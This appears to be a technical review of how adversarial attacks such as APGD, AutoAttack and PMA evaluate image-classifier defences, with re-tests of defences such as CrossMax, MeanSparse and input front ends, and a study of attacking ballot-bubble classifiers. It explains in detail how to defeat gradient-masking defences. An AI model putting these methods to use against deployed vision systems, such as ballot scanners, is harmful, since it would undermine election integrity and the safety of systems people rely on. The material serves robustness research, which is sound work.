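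With three ordinary ResNet-18s and no front ends, Square Attack left 76% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while plain PGD left 2%. Adding the front ends raised accuracy under plain PGD to 89%. APGD with EOT followed by Square Attack left 70%, and PGD with BPDA left 3%. The gap was wider with adversarially trained classifiers, which scored 90.8% under AutoAttack and 18.2% under the transferred images. Taken at face value, the AutoAttack figure would have put that model about 17 points ahead of the leader on RobustBench.

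RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models, so this one couldn't have topped the ranking, but anyone can run AutoAttack on such a model. The software then prints an easily missed warning and recommends its version for randomised defences. That version contains only gradient attacks, which the front end defeats.

AutoAttack failed only when randomness was combined with a misleading gradient. It worked on another random ensemble, which the team built from three different types of network, with adversarial training at 2/255 and no front ends. The members of this ensemble averaged 30% accuracy under PGD, and AutoAttack lowered the whole ensemble's accuracy to 29%.

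### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence "Ensemble everything everywhere" attracted attention because it promised high robustness without adversarial training. It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise and other random changes, and feeds all the copies to one network. Extra classifiers attached to the network's inner layers each produce logits. A rule called CrossMax then combines these logits so that a single fooled layer can't determine the answer.

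CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits. It then subtracts, for each class, the highest value that any layer gives it. Finally, it takes the k-th highest value for each class, with k = 3 in the released code. Here is a small example with three layers, three classes and k = 2:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, layer 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
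| Logits, layer 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Logits, layer 3 (fooled) | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Plain average | 3.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The average would choose class 2 because layer 3 is so confident. CrossMax sticks with class 1, which the other two layers prefer.

The same step that makes CrossMax resistant to one bad layer makes it hard to attack with gradients. The score of −1 for class 2 comes entirely from layer 2, so the gradient of that score contains no information about how to fool layer 1. When layer 2's value moves past another layer's, the gradient comes from that other layer instead. The score for class 1 stays at exactly 0 as long as two layers rank it first. The random noise also changes all of these values on every run.

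Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense*, plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes. With the randomness switched off, the surface became much smoother, though it still had a significant local minimum. They trained the defence with its official code and attacked 100 test images per data set at 8/255, repeating every test ten times. Each row with a plus sign adds one change to the attack in the row above it:

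| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + replace CrossMax by the average, then transfer | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, up to 100 gradients per step, hinge loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| APGD with the same transfer and EOT | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| + larger starting budget | 15.3% | 16.0% |
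| + 1,000 steps | 13.8% | 15.9% |

Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from two changes. Computing the attack on a copy of the model that averages the logits, then trying the images on the real defence, took off 21 points. The last group of changes took off another 16. (The hinge loss is a version of the margin loss.)

APGD with cross-entropy did nearly as well as the hand-tuned PGD once Zhang and colleagues ran it on the copy without CrossMax and averaged 100 gradients per step. Before that, it had lacked a model with a usable gradient. Starting with a larger budget of 3ε and shrinking it to ε gained only about a point. This option, which resembles SEA's schedule for segmentation, is already in APGD's code but is off by default.

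With only 100 images, a score near 11% has a sampling error of about three points, so the difference between 11.3% and 13.8% is too small to mean much. The drop from 61.8% is far too large for sampling error to explain. The re-test doesn't cover the larger, adversarially trained versions for which the original paper reports higher scores, because the designers hadn't released those models.

The original paper gave another reason for confidence in the defence. Its designers started from a blank picture and changed it without limit to make the model predict "cat", and the result had cat-like features. Robust models often produce such recognisable patterns, and a model with useless gradients shouldn't. Zhang's team agree that the patterns are real, but the model still had little robustness. ME-Net, one of Tramèr's thirteen defences, also produced recognisable patterns, yet its accuracy on CIFAR-10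 fell to 15% under an attack that combined BPDA with EOT.

An earlier version of the re-test had a bug, which Fort found. That version ran several attacks in sequence and measured each one's change from the previous attack's output instead of from the original image. The final images could differ from the originals by ten times the allowed budget, so the attack looked much too strong. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program checks how much they differ from the originals and runs them through the unmodified defence. This check takes almost no work, and it is needed because an attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy only if its images are within the budget.

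### MeanSparse

The errors on MeanSparse were much smaller, but they affected the top of a leaderboard. MeanSparse is an operator that designers add to a robust network after training. It works on the network's internal features. If a feature a is close to its average value μ, the operator replaces it with the average, and otherwise leaves it alone:

$$m(a) = \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le T,\\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

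The idea is that small variations around the average carry little useful information, but an attacker can exploit them. The threshold T controls how much the operator removes.

Within the threshold, m is constant, so its gradient is zero. Suppose μ = 0 and T = 0.5, and a feature is 0.45. A small push to 0.55 would cross the threshold, and the output would jump from 0 to 0.55. But the gradient at 0.45 is still zero, so paths through that feature don't affect APGD's steps. Other features still pass gradients on, which is probably why APGD overestimated this defence by a few points rather than 50.

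RobustBench reports an evaluator's results from running both versions of APGD with BPDA. It doesn't specify what replaced the operator in the backward pass, though the identity function would be the obvious choice.

| Network | Without MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD and BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

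Under AutoAttack, the operator appears to add 1.0 and 1.6 points to the two networks' scores. Under the adapted attack, both networks score lower with the operator than without it, by 2.1 and 0.6 points. These scores are all upper bounds, so they can't prove that the operator does harm, but they no longer provide evidence that it helps.

Another entry on the same leaderboard adds a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation, to a network that scores 66.56%. The combination scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% on images made by running APGD on the original network. When an add-on raises the AutoAttack score of an already robust model by a point or two, a tester should also try images made by attacking the underlying model before believing the gain.

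RobustBench welcomes adaptive evaluations like these, but it has them only for the models that somebody takes the trouble to attack.

### Ballot readers that nobody had defended

APGD can give the wrong answer even on a model with no defence. Many voting machines in the United States scan paper ballots and classify each printed bubble as blank or filled in. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six common types of model to do this from images of 40 × 50 pixels, then attacked them. The imagined attacker was a dishonest printing company that adds a faint pattern to an empty bubble so that a machine counts it as a vote. They did not test the software of any real voting machine.

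The three convolutional networks gave absurd results under APGD-CE. The table shows robust accuracy on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles. A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the whole image. "Clear marks" means the training data left out doubtful marks, and "all marks" means it included them.

| Network and training data | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
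| ResNet-20, all marks | CE | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| | Modified DLR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, clear marks | CE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Modified DLR | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, all marks | CE | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| | Modified DLR | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, quadrupling the attacker's budget raised the model's accuracy from 16.8% to 64.7%. In the third row, APGD-CE kept failing even when it could have turned a blank bubble into a filled one.

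The cause was the vanishing cross-entropy gradient described earlier, in networks that had become extremely confident on an easy task. For one image, the ResNet's logits were 49.2 and −48.6, a difference of 97.8, so the probability of the wrong class should be about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. That is below 10⁻³⁸, the smallest size that single precision stores with full accuracy. Mahmood and colleagues report that the probability came out as zero, which made the gradient of the loss zero too. A similar image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 still had a usable gradient. On the ResNet trained with clear marks, all 1,000 test images had a zero gradient at the first step of a PGD run.

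The ordinary DLR loss divides by a difference that involves the third-highest logit, and these models have only two. Mahmood's team kept the numerator and dropped the denominator:

$$L(x,y) = -(z_y - z_{\text{other}}).$$

They call this a modified DLR loss, but it is the margin loss. Its slope with respect to each logit is always 1 or −1, however confident the model is. It drops the denominator that Croce and Hein had added to protect against rescaling, but this did no harm on these models. With the new loss, accuracy fell to 0% at the full budget on every network. A linear classifier and two vision transformers had also reached 0% with cross-entropy, so the problem affected only the convolutional networks.

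The ResNet trained on clear marks also shows why testing at one budget isn't enough. At 4/255 both losses gave 100%, so a tester who stopped there would have had no reason to suspect APGD-CE.

The team believed they were the first to find masked gradients in models without a defence. Earlier work on scale-invariant attacks had already traced vanishing gradients to weights that keep growing in ordinary training, but the ballot models are an unusually clear case of this.

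Small errors in robust accuracy matter more here than on CIFAR-10. In the team's example, one candidate leads by two points, 12% of voters leave the race blank, and every ballot carries the pattern. If the pattern works on one bubble in ten, which is a robust accuracy of 90%, and 30% of voters whose ballots then show two choices submit them anyway, the other candidate wins by about half a point. Printing and scanning destroyed many of the patterns. At 16/255, the simplest convolutional network and VGG-16 read every printed blank bubble correctly, while the linear classifier misread them all.

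### Checks for a misleading result

These cases suggest several checks, most of which need only another run or two.

As the budget rises until the attacker can replace the whole image, accuracy should fall steadily to zero. Boytsov's front-end models stayed above zero even at the full budget, as did most of the convolutional ballot readers under cross-entropy. A budget of half the colour range is also a useful check, because the attacker can then turn every image into the same plain grey. A model has to give identical images the same label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10% of the time. Carlini, in *yet another broken defense*, used this limit to reject a paper that claimed over 60% accuracy on MNIST at that budget, without needing to know how the defence worked. Tramèr's team had already noticed the same kind of claim, nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, in the paper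 on error-correcting codes.

A white-box attack normally lowers accuracy more than a black-box one. On a typical adversarially trained ResNet-18 without a front end, Boytsov's team measured 42% accuracy under PGD and 53% under a version that estimated gradients from the model's scores. On the model with the front end, accuracy was 75% under the gradient attacks but 1% under Square Attack, so the gradient attacks were failing. RobustBench flags entries on which this happens. It flags k-Winners-Take-All and the neural ODE, but not MeanSparse, where Square Attack didn't do better than APGD. The comparison is also of little use for randomised models, because both attacks can fail on them.

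A tester can check an APGD result by running the attack for longer. Extra iterations should never raise the measured accuracy, and should eventually stop lowering it. The tester has to compare complete runs of, say, 100, 200 and 400 iterations, because APGD's step-size schedule depends on the length of the run. If accuracy is still falling, the attack needs more iterations. If it rises by more than random variation can explain, the attack is probably discarding successful adversarial images. Steady accuracy is weaker evidence, because an attack with a zero gradient gives the same result after 100 steps as after 100,000.

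In another check, the tester removes any unusual component, attacks what remains, and runs the resulting images through the full defence. This exposed the front end, CrossMax and the neural ODE block. BPDA is similar but keeps the component in the forward pass, and it exposed MeanSparse. This check requires the most thought of all, because the tester has to guess which component is responsible for APGD's wrong answer. If the images don't fool the full defence, the guess may have been wrong.

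Finally, a tester can try the attack on a problem with a known answer. Zhang's team used a test by Zimmermann and colleagues that keeps the defence but retrains the network's last layer, so that every test image has an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should find one every time. The attack used in the original evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere" found one only 60% of the time.

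### Automating the checks

Researchers had known about most of these warning signs since 2018 and often ignored them. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), turned them into six automatic tests that run alongside an attack:

| Problem | What the indicator measures | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
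| Noisy gradient | The loss varies by 10% or more very close to the image | EOT |
| Lost success | An earlier image fooled the model but the last one doesn't | Return the best image |
| Attack stopped too soon | The best loss was still improving in the last ten steps | More steps, or larger ones |
| Attack ignored part of the defence | The image fools the stand-in model but not the real one | Attack the whole defence |
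| Attack got stuck | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

To measure noise, the program picks s = 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 of the image. With L₀ as the loss at the image and Lᵢ as the loss at point i, it computes

$$V = \min\Big(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\Big|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\Big|,\; 1\Big)$$

and gives a warning if V is at least 0.1. For the fourth row, it tracks the best loss so far and divides the improvement over the last ten steps by the improvement over the whole run. If an attack has improved the loss by 12 in total and by 0.3 in the last ten steps, the result is 2.5%. That is above the limit of 1%, so the attack should continue.

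The tester first checks ten images for missing or noisy gradients and fixes them, because attacking the full test set is pointless without a usable gradient. After the main attack, the tester checks the indicators in the next three rows. If these show no problems and the defence still holds, the tester runs the attack on ten images without a limit. The program detects the problems automatically, but a person still has to design a better loss or a stand-in for part of the defence.

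Pintor and colleagues found the lost-success problem in the PGD code of four widely used libraries, including Torchattacks. AutoAttack has a related fault that matters when a tester transfers images from a simplified model to the real one. If AutoAttack can't fool the simplified model, it returns the original image, which can't fool the real model either.

They tried the system on seven defences with known flaws, using 100 test images for each. The figures are robust accuracies:

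| Defence | Original test | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one of its detectors) | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
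| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Running both versions of APGD and keeping the lower score would have come within two points of the repaired attack on four of the seven defences. The cross-entropy and DLR losses fail on different defences. Defensive distillation produces such extreme logits that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. Deep neural rejection tends to give all its scores nearly the same value, which makes the denominator of the DLR loss tiny and the loss no longer useful.

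On the other three defences, even the lower of the two scores was between 12% and 51%, compared with 0% to 9% under the repaired attack. These defences have a jumpy loss surface, random changes to the input, or a compression step with no gradient, and changing the loss fixes none of these problems.

The indicator for stopping too soon is less informative with APGD than with PGD. APGD usually takes tiny steps at the end of a run, so its loss levels off whether or not it has found a good point. On k-Winners-Take-All, APGD-DLR passed this check even though it left accuracy 19 points higher than the repaired attack did. The noise indicator gave a warning on all ten images.

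The sixth indicator has the opposite weakness. Pintor's team ran both versions of APGD on six more models, most of them from RobustBench, and on each model the unlimited attack failed on at least two images out of ten. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. One of the models was Carmon's. In April 2026, nearly four years after the warning, RobustBench still listed no result for it below AutoAttack's 59.53%. The warning may apply only to very large budgets, where APGD's first step can move an image far from anything the model has seen. A tester who gets this warning should try another loss at the paper's claimed budget and see whether the score changes.

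## 2021 to 2026: attacks that are stronger or cheaper than standard APGD

APGD has a usable gradient on most adversarially trained models, and the main obstacle to thorough testing is time. Several groups have tried to match AutoAttack's results with fewer gradient computations, either by leaving out some of the attacks in its ensemble or by making a single run stronger.

### The cost in gradient computations

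A 100-iteration run of untargeted APGD computes 101 gradients per image. APGD-T repeats the run for nine target classes, so it computes 909 gradients for an image that is still correctly classified after all nine runs. Each gradient requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so these totals correspond to 202 passes for untargeted APGD and 1,818 for APGD-T.

The difference in running time is smaller, because APGD-T stops attacking an image once the network misclassifies it. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) timed APGD-DLR and APGD-T on a CIFAR-10 network by Wang and colleagues. APGD-DLR took 276 seconds and APGD-T took 1,938, seven times as long. On a CIFAR-100 network of the same size, where fewer images survive the attack, APGD-T took just under six times as long.

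Researchers sometimes shorten the full test when it would take too much compute. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and uses 40 steps per attack instead of 100, which puts its robust accuracies about half a percentage point above RobustBench's. The paper argues that its comparisons are still fair because every model gets the same attack, but this is true only if the weaker attack overestimates every model's robust accuracy by the same amount.

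### Which parts of AutoAttack can go

Melis and colleagues measured what each part of AutoAttack adds. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on three adversarially trained networks and on k-Winners-Take-All, the defence with a discontinuous loss surface. The table gives robust accuracies, converted from their success rates under the l-infinity norm. The numbers in brackets are the cumulative average number of forward and backward passes per image.

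| Model | APGD-CE | + APGD-T | + FAB-T | + Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 71.7% (197) | 67.8% (1,447) | 67.7% (3,295) | 67.7% (6,682) |
| PreActResNet-18 | 61.3% (186) | 58.6% (1,267) | 58.6% (2,866) | 58.6% (5,799) |
| XCiT-L12, a transformer | 60.0% (196) | 58.1% (1,267) | 58.0% (2,850) | 57.9% (5,743) |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 34.3% (143) | 24.0% (606) | 24.0% (1,222) | 13.3% (1,784) |

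On the first network, FAB-T and Square Attack used 77% of the running time and broke one more image out of 1,000. On k-Winners-Take-All, Square Attack alone broke another 107 images. Melis and colleagues therefore recommend running only the two APGD attacks on ordinary robust models, and running the whole ensemble when a tester suspects gradient masking.

But the suspicion often comes from running Square Attack, as it did with Boytsov and colleagues' front-end models. A compromise that needs less compute is to run Square Attack on a few hundred images and extend it to the rest only if it beats APGD on them.

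Switching random starting points and EOT on or off changed the final accuracy by at most 0.2 points on the three ordinary networks and 0.5 on k-Winners-Take-All. This isn't a reason to omit EOT on randomised defences, because none of the four models is random. The "EOT" setting also controlled only whether the attack computed a gradient before its first step or began with a gradient of zero. The setting added only about one pass per run, whereas averaging even two gradients per step would have added far more.

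Without FAB-T and Square Attack, APGD-T's nine runs take up most of the computation. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) keeps APGD but replaces the rule of targeting the wrong classes with the highest scores. It looks for promising targets by assuming that the network is almost linear over medium distances. The paper reports that this attack succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did and on some others, and that it ran five times faster on ImageNet.

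### Switching losses during a run

An untargeted run takes about a seventh as much compute as APGD-T, so a stronger untargeted attack could save compute. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) tests plain PGD that switches losses during the run. The attack takes 100 iterations with a fixed step of ε/4, using cross-entropy for the first third, the margin loss for the second and DLR for the last.

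On 15 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, the alternating attack left accuracy 0.42 points lower on average than the best of untargeted APGD-CE, APGD-DLR and FAB, without using momentum or an automatic step size. The original GAIR-AT model kept 66.37% accuracy under APGD-CE, 60.19% under APGD-DLR and 59.69% under the alternating attack, which is practically the same as its 59.64% under AutoAttack.

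In their control experiments, a two-loss attack that switched from cross-entropy to the margin loss halfway lowered accuracy by an average of 1.05 points more than the better of the two losses used alone for 100 steps. Running each loss separately for 50 steps, and counting an image as broken if either run broke it, would have gained 0.77 of those points. The other 0.28 came from starting the second loss where the first had stopped. Replacing the fixed step in the three-loss attack with one that falls from 2ε to zero gained only another 0.15 points.

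Starting with cross-entropy also beat the reverse order on all 15 models, by 0.2 to 0.9 points. A plausible reason is that cross-entropy raises the score of every wrong class in proportion to its probability, while the margin loss raises only the highest-scoring one. Cross-entropy can therefore make a new class competitive before the second loss concentrates on the strongest. Switching between the margin and DLR losses gained almost nothing.

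### Replacing APGD's first two steps

Under the l-infinity norm, PGD and APGD use only the sign of each gradient value. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, kept its size as well. Their method stores a hidden change δ that may exceed the budget, and clips only the copy that it adds to the image:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^{t} + \alpha\,\nabla L\big(x + \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon(\delta^{t})\big).$$

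Suppose strong gradients have pushed one hidden value to +20, although the budget allows only +8. A weak gradient in the other direction lowers the hidden value to +18, so the image stays at +8. If the attack stored the clipped value instead, the same gradient would move the image to +6, because clipping would have discarded the extra +12 from the earlier, stronger gradients.

The team replaced the first two steps of a 100-step APGD-CE run with this method and tested it on 11 models. Accuracy was 0.6 to 3.0 points lower than under standard APGD after two steps, but only 0 to 0.33 points lower after all 100. On one CIFAR-10 network, the gap shrank from 3.03 points to 0.05. The CIFAR tests also used twice the usual budget, and the new steps needed a step size tuned for each model, a kind of tuning APGD was designed to avoid. The method is more useful for attacks that run for only a few steps.

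### A hybrid that starts with a different loss

Al-Najjar and Jelasity got more from changing a single step. APGD computes one gradient at the starting point before it enters its main loop. In their Variant A, this first gradient comes from cross-entropy and all later ones from the DLR loss. Variant B does the opposite. These are the robust accuracies for the CIFAR-10 network timed above:

| First gradient | Later steps use CE | Later steps use DLR |
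|---|---|---|
| CE | 70.28% (APGD-CE) | 67.67% (Variant A) |
| DLR | 69.55% (Variant B) | 68.23% (APGD-DLR) |

They conclude that cross-entropy is better for the start of the run and DLR for the main part. Their evidence is clear for the main part but mixed for the start. When the later steps used cross-entropy, starting with *DLR* gave the stronger attack, both on this network and on the seven others where they tried it. In both columns, the attack was stronger when it started with a different loss from the one that followed. Antoniou and colleagues' experiment, which gave each loss half of the run, is better evidence for putting cross-entropy first.

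Some of the effect could come from how APGD stores its best point. Cross-entropy is always positive, while the DLR loss is negative as long as the model classifies the image correctly. If Variant A compares the two losses directly, no correctly classified image can replace the starting point as the best so far. Each time the attack halved its step size, it would then return to the starting point and repeat the cross-entropy step at the smaller size. The paper doesn't explain how Variant A handles the stored value.

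Variant A+ adds a few steps before the DLR stage. For each image, it takes the class t with the tenth-highest logit and maximises the targeted DLR loss with its sign reversed. This pushes the image away from both class t and the true class. For example, if the true class has logit 10, the third- and fourth-ranked classes have 4 and 3, and the tenth has 0, the reversed loss is (10 − 0)/(10 − 3.5), or 1.54. Lowering the true logit to 9 raises the loss to 9/5.5, or 1.64. The extra steps also raise the third and fourth logits, and together these changes widen the search much as cross-entropy does.

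The attack updates t at every step. It switches to the ordinary DLR loss at the first large jump in the share of images whose tenth-ranked class has stayed the same. It finds this point on the first batch and switches after the same number of steps on the remaining batches.

With one run of 100 steps, Variant A+ took as long as APGD-DLR and about a seventh as long as APGD-T. The accuracy it left was within 0.2 percentage points of APGD-T's result on seven of eight networks. The exception was a network for house numbers (SVHN), where Variant A+ left 64.72% accuracy and APGD-T left 64.02%. On four further models from RobustBench, Variant A+ again came within 0.2 points, but with five restarts, which took 52% to 59% as long as APGD-T.

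Al-Najjar and Jelasity suggest replacing APGD-DLR in AutoAttack with one of their variants, but the standard version hasn't included the untargeted DLR attack since August 2020. Using Variant A+ in place of APGD-CE before APGD-T lowered accuracy by at most 0.08 points on the eight networks. Variant A+ is mainly useful as a substitute for APGD-T that takes less compute, for example to check a model during training.

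### The Probability Margin Attack

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, a paper published at CVPR 2025, changed the loss itself. Their Probability Margin Attack (PMA) maximises the highest wrong probability minus the true one:

$$L_{\mathrm{PM}} = p_{\max} - p_y, \qquad \nabla L_{\mathrm{PM}} = p_y\,\nabla(-\log p_y) + p_{\max}\,\nabla(\log p_{\max}).$$

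The first term of the gradient is the cross-entropy gradient, and the second raises the probability of the strongest wrong class. PMA weights each term by a probability, whereas equal weights would give the gradient of the ordinary margin loss, because log p_max − log p_y = z_max − z_y.

For a model that gives four classes the probabilities 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, these are the slopes of three losses with respect to each logit:

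| Loss | True class | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.40 | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| Probability margin | −0.36 | +0.28 | +0.06 | +0.02 |
| Logit margin | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The probability margin still raises classes 3 and 4, but less than cross-entropy does. The margin concentrates on the strongest rival class as the attack nears the decision boundary. When classes 1 to 4 have probabilities of 0.47, 0.46, 0.05 and 0.02, the margin's slope for class 3 falls to 0.0005, compared with 0.05 for cross-entropy.

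The loss also ranks images better than cross-entropy does. In the earlier example, it is −0.20 at image A and −0.01 at image B, so an attack would correctly select B.

PMA follows the two-stage procedure of the Margin Decomposition (MD) attack by Ma and colleagues instead of using APGD's step rule. For the first 25 of its 100 steps, it uses only one of the loss's two terms, p_max or −p_y, and then it uses both. In each stage the step size falls smoothly from 2ε to zero. In the published listing, a single run starts with −p_y, whose gradient is the cross-entropy gradient times a positive number. Since PMA uses only the sign of the gradient, the first 25 steps of that run are ordinary cross-entropy steps, which makes PMA another hybrid that begins with cross-entropy.

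### How much each change gained

Xie and colleagues tested 29 of the highest-ranked models on RobustBench. They ran both PGD and APGD with several losses, so the effect of the loss can be separated from that of the attack algorithm. The table gives the average fall in robust accuracy, in percentage points, calculated from their results.

| Change to the attack | CIFAR-10 (10 models) | CIFAR-100 (8) | ImageNet (11) |
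|---|---|---|---|
| From PGD to APGD, both with the new loss | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| From the best of CE, DLR and margin to the new loss, all in APGD | 0.23 | 0.52 | 1.22 |
| From APGD with the new loss to the full PMA | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| From PMA to AutoAttack | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

APGD's momentum and step-size rule gained very little on these models. The new loss mattered most on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The two-stage procedure gained more than half a point on every dataset, though the table doesn't show how much of that came from its starting point and how much from its step sizes. The loss matters less in attacks that already use this procedure. PMA beat MD, which uses logits in the same procedure, by only 0.12 points on CIFAR-10, 0.08 on CIFAR-100 and 0.27 on ImageNet.

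Restarts didn't help when the total number of steps was fixed. On six of the models, the team split the 100 steps into five runs, and accuracy was 0.2 to 0.5 points higher than with one long run. Using Adam, the optimiser that Gowal and colleagues had favoured, also weakened PMA.

PMA took 718 seconds on one ImageNet network, compared with 22,328 for AutoAttack. In Xie and colleagues' table, PMA beats AutoAttack by 0.03 points on two CIFAR-10 models and ties with it on a third, although they write that it won on all three. To beat AutoAttack consistently, they ran APGD-T after PMA and called the combination PMA+. It lowered accuracy 0.02 to 0.15 points further than AutoAttack did on all 29 models, in a quarter of the time.

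Both groups tested the same four networks by Wang and colleagues, so their attacks can be set side by side (robust accuracy in %):

| Network | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | Variant A+ | PMA | APGD-T | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 70.28 | 68.23 | 67.44 | 67.33 | 67.29 | 67.31 |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.48 | 71.61 | 70.74 | 70.67 | 70.73 | 70.70 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 44.06 | 39.59 | 38.94 | 38.92 | 38.81 | 38.79 |
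| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 48.12 | 43.92 | 42.88 | 42.83 | 42.70 | 42.68 |

The PMA and AutoAttack figures come from Xie's team and the rest from Al-Najjar and Jelasity. Both groups measured APGD-CE and APGD-DLR, and their results agree to within 0.1 points, so the comparison is reasonably safe. PMA and Variant A+ are almost equally strong and need only 100 steps each. Both close most of the roughly one-point gap between untargeted APGD-DLR and APGD-T.

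### The million-image test

PMA's speed allowed Xie and colleagues to attack five ImageNet models on a million pictures. They took the pictures from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, after removing missing images, icons and statistical outliers. These pictures have no ImageNet labels, so the team measured "relative robustness", the share of pictures on which the attack fails to change the model's own prediction.

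Relative robustness was above 59% on the ImageNet test images and below 19% on the new set, and the models' ranking changed. PGD with cross-entropy would have overstated robustness on the new set by roughly 3 to 12 points. AutoAttack would have taken months on the full set, so the team ran it on 10,000 randomly chosen images, where it lowered robustness by 0.1 to 0.8 points more than PMA did.

The number of pictures can't explain the fall, which the team describes as a gap between small-scale and large-scale evaluation. With a true value near 17%, a random sample of 10,000 has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so it would have shown practically the same fall. The kind of picture is a better explanation. Many web pictures show nothing that fits any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and a model's answer may change easily when no class fits. The team tried to address this mismatch by testing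 CLIP with captions instead of ImageNet classes. PMA was again the strongest single attack, by 0.05 to 0.16 points.

### Models outside these selections

Nearly all the models in these comparisons are adversarially trained networks with usable gradients, so the gains may not carry over to defences that mask their gradients.

PMA may also fail on some models that APGD-DLR handles well. Its gradient contains the same probabilities as the cross-entropy gradient and underflows in the same way, so PMA will probably get stuck on Atzmon's model. Before using PMA on an unfamiliar defence, a tester should check the size of the logits or rescale them as Yu and Xu did.

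The new attacks can still find errors that AutoAttack misses, even on models it seems to evaluate accurately. Xie and colleagues ran PMA and 16 other attacks, one after another, on their ten CIFAR-10 models. On nine of them, accuracy under the combined attacks was at most 0.18 percentage points lower than under AutoAttack. On the tenth, a mixed classifier by Bai and colleagues, it was 67.07%, compared with 68.06% under AutoAttack.
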